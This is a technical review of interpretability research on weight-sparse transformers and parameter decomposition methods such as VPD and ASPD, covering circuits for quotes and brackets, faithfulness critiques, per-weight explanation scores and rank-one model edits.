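The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two neurons in the first MLP layer and one later attention head, head 82 in layer 10. The embedding of (" is visible in one residual channel and that of (' in another. The two neurons read these channels and write to two others. Channel 985, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of quote. Channel 460, the "quote type classifier", is positive for (" and negative for ('.

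Gao and colleagues' text calls 985 and 460 neurons, but their diagram shows residual channels, and a GELU neuron could not output a strongly negative number. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, identify the neurons as number 863, which responds to double quotes, and number 2,790, which responds to single ones. If 863 adds to both channels, while 2,790 adds to the first and subtracts from the second, the activations (simplified to whole numbers) are

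| Token | Neuron 863 | Neuron 2,790 | Channel 985 (any quote) | Channel 460 (which quote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (' | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head 82 computes its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460. Its query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so the attention score is high at the opening quote, where the key is high. The head copies the 1 or −1 from there to another residual channel. A positive number in that channel raises the score of ") and a negative number raises the score of '). On this reading, the nine edges are two weights into the neurons, four out of them, one into the key, one into the value and one out of the head.

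Treating the query as constant is a slight simplification. Replacing it with a constant for all training text raised the model's average loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant captures most but not all of what the query does. Parts of the circuit also remain unexplained. The two neurons, the shared query-key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only nine of which are needed to close quotes. Only some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

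### Predicting a mistake

A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens is above it, with an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one open bracket among ten is below it, at 0.1. In a nested list of 40 tokens, however, the average drops to 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict one closing bracket.

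Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, which failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error. Because these inputs differ from those used to find the circuit, the mistakes are better evidence for the explanation than a low task loss.

The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. The team had to remove redundant parts by hand and rescale two activations to compensate. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is only partly understood. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen these tasks because they looked simple.

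### Smaller circuits, weaker models

When a sparse model and a dense model had the same loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits further but makes its predictions worse. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because those weights can be placed among more possible connections. Gao and colleagues could not scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making them less readable.

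Circuit size is only one measure of readability. Another is whether each node is either on or off, which would make it easy to describe. The team tested this by replacing each node's activation with one of two values, and sparser models tended to do worse. One node in the bracket circuit, for example, has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

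Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Modern processors are fast when they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form such blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion otherwise. During training, many neurons also stop responding to any input.

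The team therefore thinks models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. In a 2025 post about the work, Leo Gao wrote that the aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper allows for a pessimistic answer, that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

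A sparse model may still help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. Training favored correct predictions even when a calculation began in one model and finished in the other. They then gave the dense model a string with a double quote and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel as if the quote were single. Translated through the bridge, this change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary.

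Deleting weights from a trained network does not appear to be an easy substitute for sparse training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular, but not its computation. Other researchers leave the dense model intact and try to express its matrices through simpler parts, as Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*.

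### Circuits that solve the task differently from the model

The search for a circuit optimizes only task loss and size, so the circuit it finds may not work the way the complete model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, examined this problem in two-layer models trained on simple English stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. In the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that they were unfaithful to the complete models.

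One task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. Drori then changed the right answers to nonsensical ones, "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the required word. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is mildly reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes, but a method that finds small circuits for behaviour the model never learned can also find wrong circuits for behaviour it did learn.

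Drori also compared activations before and after pruning. In the complete model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. The pronoun circuit contained no query or key nodes, so the same head averaged all tokens equally. It still worked because its remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names, so the other tokens added almost nothing to the average. In another circuit, a node that responded positively to male names in the complete model responded negatively to female names after pruning. Reading only the pruned circuits would therefore give an incorrect description of how both components behave in the complete model.

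The clearest discrepancy came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can choose the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name, or the one opposite to the gender of the second. Both rules work when the two names differ in gender, as they always did in the examples used for pruning, but only the first rule works when the names have the same gender. One of the complete models got same-gender sentences right 81% of the time, so it must have relied mostly on the first name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the required loss. Many of those gave the right pronoun a probability near zero in same-gender sentences, because they used the second name instead.

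Normalization may be part of the reason. Suppose that in the complete model's residual stream, the component that favours the right answer has size 10 and everything else has size 100. After the whole vector is rescaled to length 1, the useful component is about 0.10. If pruning reduces the useful component to 1 and everything else to 2, the useful component after rescaling is about 0.45. A few nodes can then have an effect that took many nodes in the complete model. When Drori fixed the rescaling factors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the factors helped one model's circuits handle names of the same gender but made another's worse, so it isn't a complete solution.

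### How much the criticism changes

Drori mostly switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues do. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have been more faithful, but with them even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter under the post, who appears to be from the original team because they refer to "our experiments", reports that zeros generally gave larger circuits in those experiments. The commenter also calls the evidence about changed attention patterns and node activations "very crisp".

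Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test gives each supposedly irrelevant node a value it had in some other text, instead of its average, and swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. The circuit should still work after these changes. Gao and colleagues argue that using averages rarely makes a circuit look better than it is, and they point out that switching off only the circuit's nodes ruins performance on the task. This last result shows that the nodes matter to the complete model, but not that they do the same job there as in the circuit.

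Another comment on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which excluded nodes to switch off in order to maximize the loss. If two excluded nodes contribute 5 and −4 to a score, removing both changes it by only 1, while removing just the first changes it by 5. A circuit that works only because errors cancel would fail this test.

Drori criticizes the search for circuits, not sparse training. This casts more doubt on the figure of 16, which depends entirely on that search, than on the circuits for quotes and brackets, which the team also checked by hand. Drori proposes remeasuring circuit sizes with a search that accounts for faithfulness.

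### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim select a nonzero weight and ask on which texts it matters, without choosing a task first or searching for circuits. Their goal, according to an early description quoted in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), was to write a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters.

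The procedure first sets the weight to zero and calculates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it at every position in a body of text. It keeps the positions that together account for 90% of the total, along with up to eight tokens on either side of each. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then uses these passages to write 100 candidate rules, each a small Python function that returns true or false for a position. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model connects channel 690 to neuron 1,203 in layer 6, and its best rule returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

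The next step measures four losses for each rule: L₀ with the weight intact, L₁ with the weight deleted everywhere, L₂ with the weight restored only where the rule is true, and L₃ with the weight restored only where the rule is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Deleting the "import" weight raises the average loss by 0.00042, for example from L₀ = 2.34000 to L₁ = 2.34042. Restoring the weight only at "import" and "from" brings the loss back to 2.34000, so recovery is 1. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss at 2.34042, so inverse is 0 and the score is 1, to the precision reported.

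Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, provides a less tidy example. Deleting one of its weights changes the loss by 0.000033, and the best rule for when the weight matters is that the current token is a punctuation mark or a similar separator. Restoring the weight only on those tokens leaves 0.000007 of the change, so recovery is 0.79. Restoring it only on the other tokens leaves 0.000027, so inverse is 0.19. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse (0.81), so it is 0.79.

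A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75. The rule must be true at no more than half of all positions, because a rule that is always true would get a perfect score without explaining anything. A rule that is true at a random 40% of positions scores only about 0.4, because its recovery is about 0.4 and its inverse is about 0.6.

### How many weights pass

The four models in the comparison are the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70m. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim randomly sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers only, so the rates below don't apply to attention or embedding matrices.

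| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on one unseen text | Passes reliably on ten unseen texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy. It includes only weights whose average score over ten unseen texts is at least 0.75 and clearly higher than chance variation could explain. Most of the dense models' apparent successes fail this test. Lasting differences between weights account for 85 to 90% of the variation in scores for the sparse models and 47% for Pythia-70m, where the rest comes from the choice of text.

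The study's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns and which the paper doesn't explain. The abstract on the ICML 2026 website, titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the rounded figures for one unseen text. On the strictest test, the range for sparse models is 9.6 to 15%. For the OpenAI model, the reported margins of error suggest that the first two columns come from about 150 weights and the last from about 440, so part of the drop from 35.3 to 15.0% may be due to the choice of weights.

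Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but that majority includes the zeros. If 990 of 1,000 weights are zero and 15% of the other ten have an explanation, only one or two nonzero weights are explained. Zeros do make a network simpler, but what they contribute can be explained without a language model.

### Large and small effects

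In all four models, deleting one weight changed the loss by anywhere from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.001. By comparison, deleting the super weight of Llama-7B raises the loss by more than 5. For the smallest effects, the measurement is mostly numerical noise, and a rule can score well by accident.

The sparse models have many weights with effects above 0.0001, and about a quarter of these pass the strict test. The dense models have very few weights in this range, and the sample from Pythia-70m contained none. This fits the idea that a dense model spreads each computation over many weights while a sparse model has to concentrate it in a few. But the difference in effect size doesn't explain the whole gap, since the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

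The percentages depend on the method as well as on the weights. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with other language models changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules are also very simple. Most only check whether the current token is on a list, and the longer ones rarely depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens.

One weight in the quote circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote while a string is still open. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The best rule based on the current token and the eight before it scored 0.83. Other weights may fail because their rules would have to refer to meaning or grammar, which a short test on tokens can't express. A richer language for rules could therefore raise the pass rates.

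### When a weight matters and what it does

A high score shows that someone can predict when a weight matters, which is possible without knowing how the weight contributes to the answer. For the weight of −2 in the exclusive-or network, the rule "both inputs are 1" would score a perfect 1, but it doesn't include the fact that the weight cancels the excess from another neuron.

Combining the rules for all of one neuron's weights gets closer to an explanation. Neuron 1,863 in the OpenAI model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Several of these weights matter for numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits, a detail that the label "detects digits" would omit.

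A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech. Six positive weights matter for words such as "said" and "whispered", and three negative ones for words such as "thought" and "believed". The signs indicate that the neuron separates speaking from thinking, a distinction that no single rule expresses. Seven more weights matter at commas and full stops, and the remaining four respond to other words. Some of these rules would fail the test individually. One, for "would" and "could", has a recovery of only 0.27, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim interpret it partly by analogy with its neighbours. These 20 weights are the strongest of the neuron's 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the effects of the other 66 were too small to measure.

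## Splitting an ordinary network's weights into simpler parts

Sparse training confines a computation to a few weights, but it produces a new, weaker model. In an ordinary model, nearly all weights are nonzero, and deleting one usually changes very little. A mechanism in such a model may be a pattern across thousands of weights, and each weight may be part of many patterns. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for finding these patterns in a trained model.

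*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights behind this fact may belong to neurons in several layers. If one writes all the model's weights as one vector, the fact should still correspond to one direction, i.e. a list of amounts to subtract from the weights to remove the fact. Subtracting them would change the model's predictions about the colour of the sky but not its predictions for unrelated texts.

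### One matrix, many sums

The simplest pattern within a single matrix is a rank-one matrix, which is the product of a column vector and a row vector. The row determines which direction of the input the matrix responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the output. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways.

Take the matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose that its inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or of (1, 1). Here are two ways to split it:

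| | SVD, part 1 | SVD, part 2 | Split by input, part 1 | Split by input, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | (2, −2), (1, −1) | (0, 3), (0, 3) |
| Output for (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Output for (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard method in linear algebra for splitting a matrix into simpler parts. Its parts respond to perpendicular input directions and write in perpendicular output directions, and they do not depend on which inputs occur. With SVD, both parts contribute to the output for the input (1, 0), whereas with the split by input, only one part contributes for each input. SVD can't find this split because the directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) are not perpendicular.

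The split by input also explains individual weights. The 1 in the top right corner of the matrix is −2 + 3, and it has no purpose apart from those of the two terms. The −2 makes the first part's output zero for (1, 1), and the 3 supplies the output for that input.

SVD also gives too few parts. It never produces more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, but a network in superposition represents more features than that. The pentagon network described earlier stores five features in a matrix with two rows and five columns. SVD splits this matrix into two parts, while splitting it by column gives one part per feature. Finally, SVD does not account for what happens after the multiplication, including nonlinear steps that may discard a part's output.

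### Two earlier methods

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), starts with a number of parts, each as large as the whole model, and adjusts them by gradient descent to meet three conditions. The parts must add up to the model's weights. For each input, the few parts with the most influence on the output, estimated from derivatives, must reproduce that output without the others. And each part should consist of low-rank matrices in as few layers as possible.

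Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. The first was like the pentagon network, and APD found one part for each feature. The second computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers.

Full-size parts need far too much memory and computation for a language model. In the small model with 67 million parameters, each part would need 28.3 million numbers, even without the embedding matrix. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which followed later in 2025, therefore splits each matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. In an attention matrix of that model, a subcomponent needs only 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers. A mechanism that spans several matrices is then a group of subcomponents. SPD also introduced a test that ablates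 supposedly unneeded subcomponents by random amounts. At that point, researchers had applied SPD to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a full language model.

### Removing the rest in any combination

The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on SPD. It leaves the model's weights as they are and writes each matrix as

W = Σ u_c·v_cᵀ + Δ

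Subcomponent c measures how far the input extends along v_c and adds that multiple of u_c to the output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and one of the training losses keeps it small.

A separate network, trained at the same time, reads the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 1 means that the prediction depends on the subcomponent, and 0 means that one can remove it. To test these values, the program replaces W with

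W′ = Σ m_c·u_c·v_cᵀ + m_Δ·Δ

where m_c can be anything from g_c to 1, and m_Δ anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays on, while one with an importance of 0 may be on, off or in between. Two losses measure the KL divergence between the original predictions and those with W′. For one of them the program draws the values of m at random. For the other it searches for the most damaging values by gradient ascent, which is gradient descent in the opposite direction.

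This is stricter than removing all the unneeded parts together. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing only one has an effect even though removing both has none, so VPD must count both as important. The comment on Drori's circuits had suggested this kind of adversary.

The strict rule also excludes a trivial solution, in which someone invents a matrix for each training text that produces the right predictions on that text, and labels it the only important one there. One more matrix, never labeled important, could make the matrices add up to the network's weights. If only the matrix invented for a given text were switched on, the predictions would be perfect, although the invented matrices would have nothing to do with how the network works. Under VPD's rule, matrices invented for other texts may also be on, and their outputs would spoil the predictions.

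The remaining two losses keep the list of important subcomponents short:

importance loss = Σ gᵖ

frequency loss = Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + G)

Here p is a positive constant, both sums run over all subcomponents and positions and are divided by the number of positions, and G is the total of gᵖ for the same subcomponent over the whole batch of text. The frequency loss is necessary because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. If each matters at three positions, the importance values add up to 6 whether the mechanisms are merged or separate. Before dividing by the number of positions, the frequency loss is 6 × log₂ 7 = 16.8 for the merged version and 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12 for the separate one, so it favours separating them. But Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents were still used for two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along v_c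 and one when it pointed the opposite way.

### Ten thousand parts

VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the 24 matrices of the small language model and used 9,972 of them. The others had an average importance below one in a million. At an average token position, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero, about 2% of those in use. These 205 subcomponents contain at least 315,000 numbers, so they are still a long description, though much shorter than the full matrices.

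How well the model still predicts depends on what happens to the other subcomponents:

| Subcomponents switched on (without Δ) | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, reduced by random amounts within the permitted range | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

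The last column shows how much of its training computation the original model had used when it reached the same loss. It reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8%, so a version with that loss predicts as well as the original did at that point, though it may not have learned the same things. The percentages fall steeply because a model's loss improves quickly at first and very slowly later. The last 17.6% of the training lowered it only from 2.72 to 2.71. The losses in the table correspond to perplexities from 15 to about 20.

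Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure, the 10% recovered by researchers who replaced the activations of a single GPT-4 layer with a sparse approximation. VPD approximates 24 matrices at once, but in a far smaller model, so it's hard to say which result is better.

The most serious weakness appears when the search for damaging ablations runs for longer:

| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
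|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so at 160 steps the damaged model must be giving almost no probability to tokens to which the original model gives high probability. The search can reduce each subcomponent only as far as its importance value permits, so reducing a combination of subcomponents that VPD labels as unimportant can ruin the predictions. The labels are reliable for random ablations and a short search, but not for every combination of ablations.

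To measure how readable the subcomponents are, the team used a test called intruder detection. They gave a language model several passages in which a subcomponent matters and one in which it doesn't, and the model had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD did about as well as transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a wider and sparser one, but only after the team excluded importance values below 0.1.

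### Looking back one token

VPD is particularly useful for attention, where several heads can share one computation. The query and key matrices only matter through their product, so if both are sums of subcomponents, the score between two tokens is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (x·v_q) · (u_qᵀ·Θ_d·u_k) · (v_k·x′)

Here x and x′ are the vectors of the two tokens, q and k run over the query and key subcomponents, and Θ_d is the rotation for their distance d. The first and last factors depend on the text, but the middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so one can calculate it without running the model.

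In the second of the four layers, the team examined query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. They are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively, so they hardly depend on which words are present. Their middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, which makes a token attend to whatever came just before it.

This pattern appears in several of the layer's six heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on that attention. Earlier researchers usually attributed this behaviour to a single "previous token head". This layer has a head like that, but the same pair of subcomponents works in other heads too. The heads seem to read different parts of the previous token's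 vector, so together they may carry more information than one head could, though the evidence for this is weak.

A more selective pair consists of a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" and a key subcomponent for the word "it". The query subcomponent responds to most such verbs, but it is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. Without a matching key, its response has little effect on attention. However, a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

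### The princess's crown

After "The princess lost", the small model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find out which subcomponents are responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new importance values for this one prediction, again with random and adversarial ablations. This left 150 subcomponents. They then estimated the direct influence of each on the others by multiplying together its activation, its importance and the derivative of the other's activation.

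Two paths contribute most. The first starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to female names and words about women, but also to some scientific texts. Attention in the last layer copies this signal to the next position, "lost", as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token. Ablating the subcomponent that delivers the signal there changes the model's top prediction to "his". The second path starts at "lost", where subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and raise the probability of pronouns that could follow it.

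When the team repeated the search without random or adversarial ablations, it kept only six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to these two paths. The probability of "her" depends heavily on what happens to everything outside the circuit:

| Everything outside the circuit | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| switched off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| reduced by random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
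| reduced in the most damaging way found | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so the small circuit works for a sentence that wasn't used to find it. But it leaves out most of the computation, including whatever limits other predictions. Both circuits on their own give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, much as Drori's pruned circuits could outperform the model they came from. Nobody has worked out what all 150 subcomponents do.

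For "The prince lost", the adversarial search found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also in the circuit for the princess. A simple search again kept six. When the team ran the princess sentence with only those six switched on, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless a signal from the subject overrides it.

A circuit that closes the bracket in "< u , v >" shows the danger of simple tests even more clearly. Ablating its attention-output subcomponents in the second layer lowered the probability of ">" in the complete model from 0.547 to 0.015. Ablating the same subcomponents in the isolated circuit, where everything else was already off, left the probability at almost 1. An experimenter relying on the isolated circuit would have concluded that the subcomponents were irrelevant.

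### Changing every emoticon by hand

If a subcomponent has only one function, changing its output should affect only that function. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to turn every emoticon, such as ":)" or "=(", into the surprised face ":o". They chose subcomponent 2,359 in the second matrix of the third layer's MLP. This subcomponent is active on the first characters of emoticons but not on the same characters elsewhere.

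They kept v_c, the direction to which the subcomponent responds, and replaced u_c, the vector it writes:

W′ = W − (u_c + α·o)·v_cᵀ

Here o is the direction, scaled to length 1, that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula has a minus sign because the subcomponent's response to the start of an emoticon is negative. If the response is −4 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds −4 × −3 = 12 times o to the residual stream. ROME, a method for rewriting facts, also adds a rank-one matrix, but it has to find the new output by gradient descent, whereas this edit took its direction from the model's output matrix.

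The edit had the intended effect, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes its side effects as similarly low to those of ordinary fine-tuning, with some gap remaining. The fine-tuning method was LoRA, trained on 10 or 947 examples to make the same change without affecting other text. With 10 examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the hand edit in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but more in other texts. With 947 examples, it caused less disturbance in both. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the task because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons, and they call it "cherry picked". The edit shows that one of these subcomponents has a predictable effect, but it provides little evidence about the other 9,971 in use.

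### A matrix from Qwen-3-8B

A four-layer model is very small, and VPD may not work as well on larger ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on single matrices from three larger models and proposed an alternative, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD).

ASPD learns a set of features in the residual stream together with a set of rank-one components for a matrix, and pairs each feature with one component. At each token, a component is on only if its feature is present, and on average 32 are on. Training minimizes two errors:

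‖Wx − Σ u_c·(v_cᵀx)‖² and ‖r − r′‖²

In the first, the sum runs over the components that are on, which together must reproduce the matrix's output. In the second, r′ is the residual stream vector r reconstructed from the features. VPD measures how its ablations affect the model's final predictions, which may be many layers later. ASPD gets its training signal directly at the matrix, which makes it easier to train in a deep model.

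The largest test used one matrix, the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. Cao and colleagues also included a version of a transcoder, which fits the same formula without the second error.

| | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection (chance is 0.20) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Overlap between the tokens of two components | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Precision of an edit compared with a random one | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
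| Share of the edit's effect on the intended feature | 5.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |

For the last two rows, they picked a feature of the matrix's output, deleted between 1 and 50 components that affected it most, and measured how all the features changed. ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as precise as random deletions, but about 95% of the change still affected other features. (They measured this with features from a separately trained model, so ASPD didn't choose its own yardstick.)

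VPD scored close to chance on Qwen's matrix. Excluding low importance values, which had helped on the small model, raised its intruder score only to 0.26. These figures come from Cao and colleagues' own runs, and VPD's developers might have found better settings. On a matrix from GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, VPD scored 0.53 with the same exclusion, against 0.68 for ASPD. The transcoder's results show that ASPD's pairing of features and components isn't the only way to get readable parts from Qwen.

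GPT-2 small is the only model they decomposed completely, with 442,368 components for its 72 matrices. In one MLP, a component that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox passes its signal to another that responds to news in general. Deleting a query and key component from one attention head largely removed an attention pattern that earlier researchers had identified there.

ASPD's components are readable partly because the method drops two of VPD's requirements: that the components add up to the original matrix, and that the unused ones can be removed in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements to the transcoder, its intruder score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the first and to 0.22 with the second (in a version with random ablations only). They still think the second requirement is valuable, because it should produce parts that can be edited independently, but they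 don't know whether such parts can be found. Readable components may be easier to find than components that describe separable mechanisms in the weights.

### How much the training objective decides

Since every matrix has infinitely many decompositions, the losses determine which one the program finds. The parts might reflect the method's bias toward rare, rank-one pieces more than the organization of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues concede part of this. They have no reason to believe that their losses are the best ones, and they know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. They also note that the method assumes real networks have distinct mechanisms.

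Their main reply is that VPD assumes less than methods that replace parts of the network. A transcoder has more hidden units than the MLP it imitates, so it can compute things the MLP could not. Every combination of VPD's subcomponents is a set of weights that the original network could have had. This rules out explanations that depend on parts the network lacks, but it doesn't settle which of the many possible splits is right, since SVD also stays within the original network.

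The number of parts provides better evidence. Methods that describe activations tend to split broad features into ever narrower ones when given more parts to use. When the team gave VPD between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once per million tokens. The number that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the number available. VPD's count therefore seems to depend on the network and the losses, not on how many subcomponents it is given. Different losses could still give a different count, and different splits could have the same number of parts.

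Another test compared methods under several training objectives. With the usual objectives, VPD kept the loss lower than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the methods were trained with matching objectives, so some of it came from the choice of objective. VPD still did reasonably well on measures it had not been trained for, while the transcoders did well mainly on the measures they had been trained for.

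The strongest argument for VPD is its requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. If the requirement holds, explanations of single texts can be combined. For example, a model should still handle both the princess sentence and the bracket when the subcomponents for both are switched on. The breakdown at 160 search steps shows that the requirement holds only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness is too much to ask, because a thorough search can add up tiny interference from many inactive parts until it changes the output. They suggest requiring robustness only against ablations someone might realistically perform. That is sensible for editing a model, but it weakens the claim to have found the network's own mechanisms. They also don't know how much robustness is enough to combine explanations.

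Even a correct split of the matrices would leave out the steps between them. The influences in the princess circuit are derivatives computed on one sentence, so they show how strongly one subcomponent affects another in that sentence but not how the effect would change with a different input. The circuit diagram alone is not enough to calculate the model's output, because it doesn't show how the subcomponents combine inside GELU and softmax. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on this for the MLPs, which suggest that the interactions are simpler than they might have been.

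## How far single neurons can be read

Parameter decomposition finds its parts by training, and the parts it finds depend on the losses chosen for that training. Neurons require no such choice, because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately. If people could read neurons directly, they could study a model without first decomposing it.

### What a neuron's meaning explains about its weights

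In recent models such as Llama and Qwen, a neuron consists of three lists of weights (*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, 2026). Two are rows of the matrices that produce the numbers g and u, and the third is a column w of the matrix that leads back to the residual stream. The neuron adds a·w to that stream, where a is the SwiGLU activation g·σ(g)·u. The vector w is fixed, and only a varies with the text. When a is negative, the neuron adds a vector in the direction opposite to w, so researchers treat the two signs as separate "poles", which may have different functions.

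A description of one neuron therefore covers many weights. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with an older kind of MLP, has 307,200 neurons with 3,200 weights each. Together these neurons have 983 million weights, nearly two thirds of the model's parameters.

A neuron's description only partly explains its weights. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado and raises the score of "Denver", its incoming weights together pick out a direction for Colorado, and its outgoing weights together point towards "Denver". But each weight belongs to one arbitrary coordinate of the residual stream, so the description can't explain why a particular weight is 0.02 and not −0.05. The description also doesn't cover the attention matrices.

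### Inputs, outputs and predictions

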